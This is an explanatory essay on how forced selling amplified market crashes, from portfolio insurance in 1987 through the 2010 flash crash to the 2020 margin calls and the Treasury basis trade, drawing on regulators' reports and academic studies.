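An investor who wants to limit losses can buy a put option, which pays out if the market falls below a set level. Portfolio insurance imitated a put by selling shares for cash after falls and buying them back after rises, a method that loses money each time the market reverses. According to stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, the vendors expected those losses to total less than the price of a put. The largest vendor was Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, whose co-founder Hayne Leland, a Berkeley economist, had helped develop the strategy.

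In the simplest form of portfolio insurance, the investor chooses a floor below which wealth should not fall. The cushion is the difference between wealth and the floor. The investor holds a fixed multiple of the cushion in shares and the rest of the wealth in cash.

Suppose wealth is 100, the floor is 80 and the multiple is 3. The cushion is 20, so the investor holds 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If the market falls by 10%, the shares are worth 54 and total wealth is 94. The cushion has shrunk to 14 and the target for shares is now 42, so the investor must sell 12.

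With a multiple of 3, the pension fund must therefore sell 2% of its shares after each 1% fall, as a fund at a leverage limit of 3 would, even though the pension fund has no lender. Commercial programs used more complex option formulas, but their sales were of similar size. Leland writes in Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a 2011 review for the British government, that a 1% fall could easily require a 2% sale.

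The floor holds only if the investor can sell on the way down. If the market falls another 10% before the sale of 12 goes through, wealth is 88.6 instead of 89.8, and the rule requires a sale of 22.8. A sudden fall of one third would use up the whole cushion before the investor could sell anything.

### Five days of selling

The fullest record of the crash comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. It found that portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, an amount that had grown more than fourfold during 1987. Pension funds that adopted the strategy had typically bought more shares because they believed they could sell quickly, and this buying contributed to the rise in share prices before the crash.

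The market began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, on news that the American trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than expected and that members of Congress had proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close it was down about 10%. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that its model required it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

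The commission's trading data show how the insurers' sales grew:

| Day | Index futures sold by insurers | Share of identified futures sales, excluding market makers | Shares sold by insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 October | $0.5 billion | 14% | not reported |
| Thu 15 October | $1.0 billion | 19% | $0.3 billion |
| Fri 16 October | $2.1 billion | 26% | $0.6 billion |
| Mon 19 October | $4.0 billion | 43% | $1.7 billion |
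| Tue 20 October | $2.8 billion | 38% | $0.7 billion |

A few institutions did most of the portfolio insurance selling. Three insurers accounted for $2.8 billion of Monday's futures sales, and one institution sold shares in 13 waves of almost $100 million each. A mutual fund group facing customer withdrawals also sold heavily, accounting for about a quarter of the New York Stock Exchange's volume in the first half hour. Other traders could see that the insurers had fallen behind on their planned sales, and sold ahead of them in the hope of buying back at lower prices.

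Even on Monday, the insurers sold much less than their formulas required. Leland recalls in the Foresight review that his firm's trader said the futures market would go to zero if he placed all the required orders. The firm advised him to hold back.

### How futures and shares passed on the fall

The insurers mostly sold stock index futures, which were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares, and several vendors had no authority to sell their clients' shares. The insurers' sales pushed futures, which traded in Chicago, below the value of the underlying shares in New York. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, then bought futures and sold shares, including $1.7 billion of shares on Monday. As share prices fell, the insurers' formulas required further sales. The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) calls this the Cascade Theory and describes it as perhaps the most widely held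 view of the crash.

The arbitrageurs transmitted the selling to the stock market, but the futures market also relied on them as buyers. After about 2 p.m. on Monday, delays in the New York exchange's electronic order system made arbitrage too risky, and many of them withdrew. Futures prices fell far below the prices of the underlying shares. Investors thinking of buying shares saw the low futures price as a forecast of further falls, and shares looked expensive by comparison. The Dow lost almost 300 points, more than half of the day's total fall, in the last hour and a quarter.

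Margin calls reduced buying further. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's clearing house called for $1.6 billion of variation margin during Monday's trading. Under its rules, members with losses had to pay that day, but members with gains had to wait until the next day to receive their money. The options clearing house collected another $1 billion in four calls. A firm whose gains on futures matched its losses on options still had to find cash to cover the options before it received its futures gains. Another $3 billion of calls followed on Tuesday morning.

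Firms turned to their banks for the money, and some banks withdrew credit lines because they feared that a firm or clearing house would fail. The Chicago clearing house owed two large firms $1.5 billion and did not pay them until after 3 p.m. on Tuesday, many hours late. False rumours that it was insolvent kept investors from buying unusually cheap futures. Some market makers traded less in case their credit ran out. Neither clearing house defaulted. Before Tuesday's opening, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, announced that it would supply the financial system with cash. The Brady Commission thought far worse consequences had been a real possibility without this intervention.

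Margin calls also forced some sales, especially by small investors who had sold options, but the larger effect was probably on buyers. The payment problems increased the loop gain by raising the price impact of sales the insurers were already making.

### How a small sale can cause a large fall

Portfolio insurers' sales on 19 October totalled about $6 billion, less than 0.2% of the $3.5 trillion value of American shares. Leland calculates that a standard asset-pricing model would predict a fall in share prices of about 0.01%. Gabaix and Koijen's much larger multiplier of 5 would give a fall of slightly under 1%.

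Even with repeated rounds of selling, portfolio insurance does not explain the full size of the crash. Insured portfolios held roughly 2% of the market. If they sold 2% of their shares for each 1% fall in prices, and selling 1% of the market lowered prices by 5% (a multiplier of 5), the loop gain was 0.02 × 2 × 5, or 0.2. Repeated selling would then turn a 1% fall into one of 1.25%. The multiplier would have to be 25 for the gain to reach one.

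Gennotte and Leland's *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990) explains how price impact could become so large. In the standard model, investors have a fixed view of what shares are worth, so they buy when the price falls. In Gennotte and Leland's model, some investors know more than others, and the rest try to learn from the price. When it falls, they suspect that better-informed traders have sold on bad news, and they lower their estimate of what the shares are worth.

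Suppose the price falls by $1 and investors reduce their estimate of the value by 90 cents. They now see a bargain of only 10 cents, so the price has to fall ten times as far as it would if their estimate had not changed to attract the same amount of buying. If they reduce their estimate by 99 cents, it has to fall a hundred times as far. Portfolio insurers sell more as the price drops, which pushes it down further. If their sales grow faster than other investors' purchases, no nearby price can balance the market, and the price drops abruptly to a much lower level. Gennotte and Leland find that this can happen with relatively little hedging.

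This result depends on buyers mistaking the motive for the sales. In one calibrated example, the price impact fell by almost 99% when buyers knew that the selling was forced. This implies that insurers would do less harm if they announced their sales in advance. Leland's example is the Japanese government's sale of more than $24 billion of shares in the telephone company NTT a year after the crash. That was about four times what the insurers had sold on 19 October, but investors knew that the government was selling as part of a privatisation, and the price hardly moved. The comparison is suggestive, but an announcement also gives buyers time to raise money, and buyers in 1987 did not have that time.

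Announcing a sale could also attract traders who sell ahead of it, as the traders who anticipated the insurers' sales did on 19 October. Disclosure therefore helps only if it attracts enough buyers with cash to outweigh these sellers.

Leland supports the model by noting that large pension funds had cash but stayed out of the market, and that prices did not recover quickly. If prices had fallen only because dealers ran out of capital, they should have rebounded within days. The slow recovery is evidence against a pure shortage of buyers, but it is also what one would expect if shares had been overpriced before the crash.

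### Was portfolio insurance too small to blame?

Several prominent economists thought that portfolio insurers had sold too little to cause the crash. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) collects their arguments. Leland and his business partner Mark Rubinstein, writing in 1988, doubted that selling one share in 500 could lower the market by 20%. Merton Miller made a similar objection, and Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz calculated that the insurers' sales would have had about a hundredth of the effect needed to explain the crash.

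Kyle, who had worked on the Brady Commission's staff, and Obizhaeva reject this view, arguing that economists have wrongly extrapolated from single companies to the whole market. Traders make as many independent decisions to buy or sell index futures in one day as they make for a less liquid share in about 225 days. Selling 5% of a day's volume in futures is therefore like selling 5% of the daily volume in such a share every day for 225 days. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated price impact from about 400,000 orders in American shares between 2001 and 2005. Applied to the $13.75 billion that insurers sold during the crash, their estimate predicts a fall of 17%, compared with 0.6% under the conventional method. The Dow fell by 32% between Wednesday morning and its low on Tuesday.

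The 17% figure is rough. The same formula predicts a 46% fall in the crash of October 1929, when the market fell 25%, and a 6% fall three days after Black Monday, when futures briefly dropped 22%. Still, these errors are small compared with the hundredfold gap that made portfolio insurance look irrelevant.

Markets with little or no portfolio insurance also crashed, which is hard to reconcile with the cascade theory. *The International Crash of October 1987* (Roll, 1988) found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20% that month. The American market had the fifth-smallest fall in local currency. Asian markets outside Japan began to fall severely before New York opened on Monday, 19 October, and countries with computer-directed trading tended to have smaller falls. The best predictor of a country's loss was how strongly its market had followed world share prices before the crash.

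Roll's comparison shows that a market could fall by 20% without portfolio insurance. It is weaker evidence that American portfolio insurers did no harm. With only 23 countries, the comparison cannot separate the effect of computerised trading from the effects of other differences between the countries. Monday's falls in Asia also came after a record 108-point drop in the Dow on Friday, when portfolio insurers were already selling heavily. Finally, a common response to world prices does not explain why world prices fell.

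Two other accounts give more weight to investors' own decisions. Wigmore (1998), in *Revisiting the October 1987 Crash*, attributes the crash to panic over high share prices, rising interest rates and the proposed restrictions on takeovers, though he agrees that portfolio insurance overwhelmed the New York exchange's market makers. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, surveyed investors just after the crash. About half of the institutions and a third of the individuals had thought or talked about 1929 in the days before the crash. Only 5.5% of institutions said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some policy of selling after losses. Shiller suggests that many insured funds would have sold anyway, because investors were selling to limit losses long before the software existed.

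The 5.5% is a share of institutions rather than money, so it is a poor guide to how much the insured funds sold. But Shiller's last point is difficult to dismiss, because nobody can observe what those funds would have done without the formula. The most defensible reading is that news and high valuations started the fall and portfolio insurance made it considerably faster and deeper in the United States, though how much deeper is uncertain.

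### What changed after the crash

The Brady Commission recommended circuit breakers, rules that pause or limit trading when prices move too far or too fast, and wanted them coordinated across shares, futures and options. Events on Tuesday 20 October had shown why this was needed. The New York exchange stopped its member firms from using its electronic system for arbitrage on their own account, which took buyers away from futures, and futures fell 27% in just over two hours. When the Chicago exchange then suspended futures trading, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes, but it lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened. Exchanges later introduced planned pauses, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*.

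The crash also exposed a flaw in portfolio insurance itself, which assumed that a fund could sell large amounts quickly without moving the price much. That assumption was reasonable for the first few users but became less accurate with every fund that adopted the strategy, and no fund could tell from its own model how many others would be selling. Pension and mutual funds have mostly avoided such strategies since 1987. Many investors instead buy products with built-in protection, which the providers get by buying put options from banks. Leland points out in the Foresight review that the banks hedge those options by selling as the market falls, so the forced selling has moved to them.

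## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. In the crash of October 1987, portfolio insurers' selling had taken several days. The 2010 crash started when a mutual fund group sold futures to hedge its shares, not with a margin call. Its sales turned into a crash because automated trading systems at many firms were reacting to the same prices and volumes.

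The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, released on 30 September 2010. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, wrote it with colleagues at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares.

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Its order book shows everyone how many contracts traders want to buy or sell at each price, but not who placed the orders.

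| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund group's algorithm starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls 3% |
| 2:45 | It falls another 1.7% in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | With fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders left, the exchange's system stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | The E-mini reopens slightly higher and gains more than 40 points in three minutes |
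| 2:45–3:00 | Many single shares continue to fall, a few of them to a penny |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier level |

Duffy (2010), chairman of the exchange's owner, told the Senate that the E-mini ranged between 1,143.75 and 1,056 points in the hour from 2 p.m., a gap of almost 8%.

### How the automated systems reacted to one another

The fund group programmed its algorithm to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume is a sensible guide if heavy trading means many investors are willing to buy. On the three previous days, about 5,900 E-mini contracts were traded in an average minute. At that pace the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute and taken more than two hours, but on 6 May it took about 20 minutes. The same group had previously taken over five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture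 of manual trading and algorithms that also took account of price and time.

High-frequency traders, whose computers trade many times a second and hold positions only briefly, were among the first buyers. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. In the last 14 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the CFTC and SEC staff. The algorithm counted all these trades as volume, although hardly any came from investors who wanted to own the contracts.

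The programme's sales therefore helped to raise its own target, though this effect was probably modest. If half of all buyers sell again at once, a contract changes hands about twice before it reaches somebody who keeps it (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Suppose the programme sells S contracts a minute and unrelated trading comes to V. Then

S = 0.09 × (V + 2S)

which makes S about 11% of V instead of 9%. Each contract would have to change hands about 11 times before the programme's sales could keep growing on their own. Most of the extra volume must have come from elsewhere, including from investors who sold because prices were falling.

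Falling prices also drove away the usual buyers. Market makers, which are firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day, program their systems to stop trading when something looks wrong. Typical limits cover the size of the firm's position, its losses, and how far a price may move before a person has to look at it. The systems also check incoming prices, because trading on faulty data can ruin a firm within minutes. Firms told CFTC and SEC staff that data integrity was their biggest concern. A real fall of 5% in under five minutes looks much like a data error, so it can trip these checks.

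Each firm that stopped trading withdrew its buy orders, so the next sale moved the price further and pushed more firms past their thresholds. These thresholds forced few sales, but they raised the loop gain by increasing the price impact of everyone else's sales. Bouchaud describes a milder version of this loop, in which the gap between buying and selling prices widens as volatility rises, and the wider gap adds to volatility. The 1,050 contracts of buy orders left at 2:45:28 were less than 1% of the number in the book that morning, and they would have covered only about ten seconds of trading at the previous days' average pace.

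The exchange's pause, called Stop Logic, is meant to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. These sales can push the price down further and trigger more stop orders. If such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six points, the system stops matching orders for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then sets the reopening price. On 6 May buyers returned during those five seconds. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credits the pause with the recovery. The timing is consistent with that, but the price might have recovered without the pause, since it was low enough to give buyers a strong reason to return.

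### From futures to single shares

As in 1987, arbitrageurs carried the fall from Chicago to New York. This time they sold exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, as well as individual shares.

The worst disruption in individual shares came after the futures had begun to recover. Many share dealers' systems had paused when prices fell, and staff had to decide whether the data were right and how much risk the firm could bear before switching them back on. They also worried that exchanges might later cancel trades made at extreme prices. A dealer who bought a share at $5 and sold it at $30 would lose heavily if the exchange cancelled only the purchase.

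Meanwhile, sell orders kept arriving. Many came from small investors whose stop orders had become instructions to sell at any available price. When the real buy orders ran out, these sell orders traded against stub quotes, which were offers to buy at a penny or to sell at an extremely high price. Dealers posted stub quotes to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price, and nobody expected the quotes to result in trades. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at around $40 earlier that day, sold for a penny.

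Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled these trades, so most of the sellers got their shares back, but investors who had sold at a loss of 50% did not.

The E-mini trades in one place, so a single pause stopped all trading in it. American shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, and in May 2010 no mechanism paused trading in an individual share across all of them. In a study of the crash, the economist Ananth Madhavan found that the exchange-traded funds that fell to stub quotes tended to be those whose trading was spread more widely across venues. Regulators later introduced price limits for individual shares.

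### What the fastest traders did

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. It uses confidential exchange records, which identify the accounts on both sides of each trade, to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded.

They classed an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold all day without building up much of a position. On 3–5 May, its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its position during the day had to stay close to its end-of-day position. They labelled the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers, about 190 of whom were active on an average day. The classification used only those three days before the crash, so an account stayed in its group even if it behaved differently during the crash.

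The 16 accounts had done about a third of all trading, but they could absorb very little selling. Their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. While the price was falling on 6 May, investors who were net sellers for the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than net buyers bought, which was more than intermediaries could hold. Most of the difference went to a middle group of traders that probably included arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

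Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang that could explain why this capacity was so small. In the model, being ready to trade at all times is costly, so market makers carry enough capacity for ordinary days but too little for a rare, very large sale. When such a sale comes, the price has to fall until it attracts other buyers.

The High Frequency Traders also traded differently from textbook market makers, who buy as the price falls and sell as it rises. In the three days before the crash, the High Frequency Traders made 34% of the purchases in which the buyer accepted a price already on offer. They made 58% of such purchases among the last 100 contracts bought before the price rose, and 15% among the first 100 bought at the new price. They were quick to buy the last contracts at the lower price, and then often sold contracts at the higher price. When prices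 fell, they did the reverse.

Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the relation between price changes and traders' positions, measured second by second, changed during the crash. They found that it did for Market Makers, but found no significant change for High Frequency Traders while the price was falling. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell considerably further as they sold. The Market Makers kept their contracts until trading resumed.

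A 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The published version emphasises that their behaviour did not change, which seems to reflect a change of view, although the two findings are compatible. A trader who never holds more than a few thousand contracts and sells them within minutes does little harm when other buyers are waiting, but during a large wave of selling, the same trader puts the contracts straight back into a falling market.

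The fall lasted only 13 minutes, so the test could have missed a moderate change in behaviour. The records also cover only completed trades, so they show who sold but not who cancelled their buy orders first.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report described the fund group's programme as the trigger for the crash. CME Group disputed this the next day, calling the sales a legitimate hedge of a $75 billion portfolio and noting that other traders could not have known how large the programme was. The programme accounted for 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. More than half of it went through after the price began to rise.

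The regulators' figures show that the programme had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when trading paused. It sold the other 40,000 in a few minutes while the market recovered, which is good evidence that its size alone did not cause the crash. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of the programme's orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and that the other half accepted whatever price was available.

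The 5% figure is less persuasive because it compares the programme with all sales, including those of high-frequency traders who were passing the same contracts around. A better comparison is with the 34,000 contracts by which longer-term selling exceeded longer-term buying during the fall. The programme sold about 35,000 contracts, slightly more than that imbalance. This does not prove that the programme caused the fall, because removing any other 34,000 contracts of selling would also have closed the gap. But no other trader had changed its position by as much in a single day that year.

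Most plausibly, the programme set off the crash and the withdrawal of buyers made it severe. Investors were already anxious about government debt in Europe, and buy orders were thinning before 2:32. On a calmer day, the same algorithm would have sold more slowly, to traders who could buy more.

Five years later the CFTC alleged that spoofing had also contributed to the crash. It charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded alone from London, with misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes a program that placed four to six very large sell orders at once, each at least three or four price steps above the lowest offer. The program moved the orders as the market moved, so that everyone could see them but hardly anyone could trade with them.

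Such orders can lower the price without any sale, because many trading systems compare the number of contracts offered for sale with the number buyers want. If far more are offered than wanted, the systems predict that the price will soon fall, and they sell or cancel their own buy orders. Sarao could then profit from the dip, and the price typically recovered when he switched the program off.

According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao used the program for more than four hours on the day of the crash. His orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the book. The program changed them over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. In 2016 he admitted the charges, agreed to pay more than $38 million, and pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud.

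The CFTC claims only that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which in turn contributed to the loss of buyers. He may well have done so in the hours before the crash. But he cancelled his layered orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and the CFTC's list of example days includes 11 others on which he used similar tactics without any comparable crash. His admission settles what he did, but it is little evidence of how much his trading contributed to the crash.

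CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash and adding that regulators had reached the same conclusion. This is hard to reconcile with the joint report, which traces the fall to a sale in the futures market.

### Treasuries in 2014, sterling in 2016 and European shares in 2022

Similar episodes followed in other markets, and different automatic limits mattered in each.

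On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds jumped and fell back within 12 minutes, with no obvious news. The yield on ten-year bonds, which moves in the opposite direction to the price, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded. Trading never halted, and the important limits were the firms' own risk controls. High-frequency firms cut the size of their orders, while banks widened the gap between their buy and sell prices and for brief periods offered nothing for sale.

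Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, when few dealers were at work, and soon regained most of the loss. The Chicago exchange paused trading in sterling futures as a safeguard, but this may have made the fall worse. The much larger currency market had no such pause, and some dealers' systems there stopped quoting when the futures price they used as a reference disappeared.

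The fall in European shares on 2 May 2022 began with a typing error at Citigroup in London. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the other $189 billion to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index fell by as much as 8% and recovered most of that within minutes. A firm limit on the total size of an order would have stopped the sale before it reached any exchange.

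### Why prices recovered within minutes

These moves reversed quickly because little remained to drive them after the first wave of orders. In May 2010 the firms that stopped buying still had their capital. Their systems had paused because a threshold was crossed, and the firms could return as soon as somebody had checked the data. Bouchaud distinguishes the small amount that traders offer to buy and sell in the order book from the much larger amount they would be willing to trade. A flash crash uses up the displayed orders but leaves most of the hidden demand intact, so a pause of seconds can be enough for traders to place new orders.

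A fall driven by margin calls also uses up potential buyers' cash, so leveraged funds that might have bought must sell instead. The pressure to sell lasts after the price stops moving, because the funds still owe the clearing house cash and the higher volatility stays in its risk model for days or weeks. Each round also takes longer, because a fund may have until the next morning to meet a margin call, whereas a trading system can react to a lower price in milliseconds. The fund's sales that morning then help determine the next call. Both kinds of feedback, from trading systems and from margin calls, occurred in October 1987.

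Even a brief fall in prices can lead to large margin calls if it comes at the wrong time. By 3 p.m. on 6 May the E-mini had climbed from its low of 1,056 points to about 1,113. If the same fall had come just before the clearing house calculated the day's margin, the clearing house would have based its calls on much lower prices, and traders with losses would have had to pay even if the market recovered a few minutes later.

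## The margin calls of March 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic reached Europe and the United States, share prices fell for weeks, so clearing houses recalculated margin many times as they fell. At one point in March 2020, the main American, European and British share indices were more than 30% below their recent peaks, and American exchanges halted all share trading on four days. Clearing houses called for hundreds of billions of dollars in extra collateral. For more than a week, investors also sold US government bonds, known as Treasuries, which they usually buy when they are frightened.

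### How a volatility-based margin model reacts

Many clearing houses set initial margin roughly in proportion to estimated volatility. A common way to estimate it is an average that gives recent days more weight, which Gurrola-Perez and Murphy (2024), in *The Impulsive Approach to Procyclicality*, write as

new volatility² = λ × old volatility² + (1 − λ) × latest price change²

The decay factor λ is the weight on the model's previous variance estimate. Suppose λ is 0.94, a common choice for daily data, and volatility has been 1% a day when the price falls by 5%. The new variance estimate is 0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 5², or 2.44. Measured volatility is the square root of that, so it rises from 1% to 1.56%, and margin per dollar of position rises by 56% overnight.

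The reaction is strong because the formula squares the price change, so a 5% day counts for 25 times as much as a 1% day. A 5% rise would have raised margin as much as a 5% fall. A second 5% move the next day would take volatility to 1.95%. If the market instead calms after the first move, half of the extra variance is still in the estimate 11 trading days later.

A higher margin rate forces a leveraged fund to sell more when prices fall. The fund in the earlier example has 100 of shares, 10 of capital and a 10% margin rate. A 5% fall in share prices leaves it with 95 of shares and 5 of capital, so it has to sell 45. If the margin rate also rises by 56%, to 15.6%, it has to sell 63.

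### Why some margins jumped more than others

The decay factor alone has a large effect on the margin increase. The same 5% fall raises margin by 31% when λ is 0.97 and by 11% when λ is 0.99. A model that weights the last 250 days equally would raise it by less than 5%.

A slow model is not necessarily a safe one, though, because it can leave the clearing house with too little collateral for months. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy simulated many price paths on which daily volatility suddenly triples, from 1% to 3%, and stays there. The correct margin therefore triples too. They compared how long different models took to get close to the correct level, and how far margin rose between its lowest and highest points:

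| Margin model | Average days to reach 90% of correct margin | Average rise, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 250 days | 198 | 3.3-fold |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.99 | 152 | 3.4-fold |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.97 | 50 | 4.3-fold |
| Filtered historical simulation, λ = 0.99 | 47 | 5.3-fold |
| Filtered historical simulation, λ = 0.97 | 29 | 5.5-fold |

Large clearing houses often use some version of filtered historical simulation to set margin. The model divides each past price change by the volatility estimated for that day, then multiplies the result by today's volatility. When volatility jumps, the first few large moves are divided by an estimate that is still low, so the results are extreme. They stay in the 250-day window for most of a year and keep margin too high. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy tested simple versions of the model and expect margin to overshoot less when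 volatility builds up gradually.

Clearing houses also differ in how much past data they use to set margins. In *The CCP-bank nexus in the time of Covid-19* (2020), Huang and Takáts of the Bank for International Settlements found that those clearing shares, commodities, and futures and options tended to have short look-back periods, so their margins were more likely to start low and jump. The paper was published in May 2020, before clearing houses had released their data for March.

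The fullest record is the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO's *Review of margining practices* (2022), which draws on a survey of about 50 clearing houses. The clearing houses differed in how many days of price moves their margin on exchange-traded derivatives was meant to cover, from one to five. Some used floors or other measures to make their models respond more slowly. Margin also depended on members' portfolios, because offsetting positions need less than a one-way bet. Volatility rose far more in some markets than in others.

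### What the clearing houses called for

Between the end of February and mid-March, the initial margin that clearing houses required rose by about $300 billion, or 40%. The amount their members kept on deposit above the requirement also rose, by $115 billion.

Exchange-traded futures and options accounted for about two thirds of the $300 billion, and margin on them rose by 62%. Margin on ordinary share trades more than quadrupled from a much smaller base, while margin on interest-rate swaps and currency contracts rose by only about 20%. The review does not identify individual clearing houses, but Huang and Takáts report that initial margin doubled on the main American share index futures. JSCC, Japan's largest clearing house, doubled initial margin on Nikkei 225 share index futures. Small clearing houses generally had the steepest increases, though some of the largest raised requirements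 by more than half within five days.

To separate the models' effect from that of new trades, the standard-setters asked clearing houses to recalculate margin as if no positions had changed since the start of March. Margin on these frozen portfolios rose by about as much as actual margin, so higher volatility and the models' response to it caused most of the increase, as margin spiral theory would suggest.

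TMX, Canada's largest clearing house, tried to raise every member's initial margin by 15%, based on a broader view of the risks rather than a formula. It dropped the plan after members protested that the increase would drain cash from the market at the worst time.

Variation margin peaked on Monday 9 March, when clearing houses called for $140 billion, compared with about $25 billion on a typical day in February. Talks between Russia and Saudi Arabia had broken down the previous Friday, and oil prices collapsed when markets reopened. Calls exceeded $100 billion on five more days, the last of them 20 March.

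Clearing houses keep initial margin but pass variation margin on to the members whose positions gained, so these sums are less alarming than they look. But some clearing houses held the variation margin they collected during the day until the evening, and intraday calls reached $70 billion on 9 March. Similar delays also strained firms in Chicago in October 1987.

By comparison, most banks calculate the required initial margin on privately negotiated derivatives that do not go through a clearing house with a standard formula designed to respond slowly. The average amount posted under the rules hardly changed, from $47.5 billion in February to $50.7 billion in March, but it gave less protection. One-day gains exceeded the margin collected in over 5% of the banks' checks in March, compared with less than 1% in February, and the average shortfall rose from under $5 million to over $100 million.

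### How well firms had foreseen the calls

Clients, like intermediaries, often had trouble predicting margin calls. Among those surveyed for the review, the share who found the calls highly predictable fell from 59% in February to 40% in March, and the share who found them not predictable at all rose from 14% to 26%. Small and medium-sized clients were about twice as likely as large ones to say the March calls were not predictable at all.

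Part of the problem was that, although about three quarters of clearing houses provided a margin calculator, only about a fifth let users see how their margin would change if volatility rose. A calculator that uses today's volatility is good for pricing a new trade but not much help in deciding how much cash to keep for a crisis.

Most firms still coped. More than half of the clients reported no increase in their need for cash from cleared derivatives, and intermediaries said that clients met at least 93% of calls on the day they were due. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, likewise found in its *Holistic review of the March market turmoil* (2020) that clearing houses remained resilient, though some margin calls may have been larger than expected. The client survey covers only 48 firms, which answered more than a year later. It provides decent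 evidence about ordinary users of derivatives, but not about the few highly leveraged funds that mattered most for forced selling.

### Where the cash came from

Clients mostly met margin calls from bank deposits. Intermediaries used central bank reserves and government bonds. Even the harder-hit intermediaries paid less than about 2.5% of their liquid resources in margin each day. Banks as a group were in no danger of running out of money because of margin.

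The trouble came from firms that didn't have enough cash. In March, clients increasingly raised cash by selling securities or borrowing against them, and some, including pension funds and money market funds, may have turned to the government bond and repo markets. Insurers and pension funds faced persistent variation margin calls on their hedges, a problem that caused a much larger crisis for British pension funds in 2022.

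Investors also withdrew money from money market funds, which many firms treat as a substitute for cash. Crane Data, a firm that tracks these funds, quotes the FSB's finding that the withdrawals led to selling pressure on the short-term company and bank debt the funds held. Holding money in such a fund protects one firm, but when many firms withdraw in the same week, the fund has to sell assets, and the shortage of cash spreads to the market for those assets.

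Meanwhile, large American commercial banks increased their cash assets from $789 billion at the end of February to $1.5 trillion in early April, according to Huang and Takáts. Expected margin calls were only one of many reasons for this. Because banks were holding more cash, variation margin paid to a firm with gains did not necessarily return to the market as purchases.

### The Treasury basis trade

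Hedge funds had a particular reason to sell Treasuries. Many held them for the basis trade, in which a fund buys a Treasury with borrowed money and sells a futures contract on the same kind of bond. The futures price is usually a little too high relative to the bond's price, and the two converge by the delivery date. The fund earns the difference whether bond prices rise or fall.

The difference is tiny, so the trade is worth doing only with a lot of leverage. Suppose a fund buys bonds for 100, borrows 99 against them in the repo market and posts 1 of initial margin on the futures. It has used 2 of its own money, so its leverage is 50. If the trade earns 0.10 after financing costs, the fund makes 5% in a few months. Bloomberg's *Before Fed Acted, Leverage Burned Hedge Funds in Treasury Market* reported that some funds used that much leverage, and cited an estimate by JPMorgan's strategists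 that leveraged funds' basis positions could be as large as $650 billion.

*Leverage and margin spirals in fixed income markets during the Covid-19 crisis* (Schrimpf, Shin and Sushko, 2020) describes how futures prices rose faster than bond prices in March 2020. Suppose the futures rise by 1 and the bonds by 0.6. The fund has lost 0.4, a fifth of its capital, on a trade that will still pay off if it can wait. But it owes 1 in variation margin immediately, while the gain on its bonds brings in no cash until it sells them or borrows more against them. If higher volatility also raises its initial margin by 56%, it needs another 0.56.

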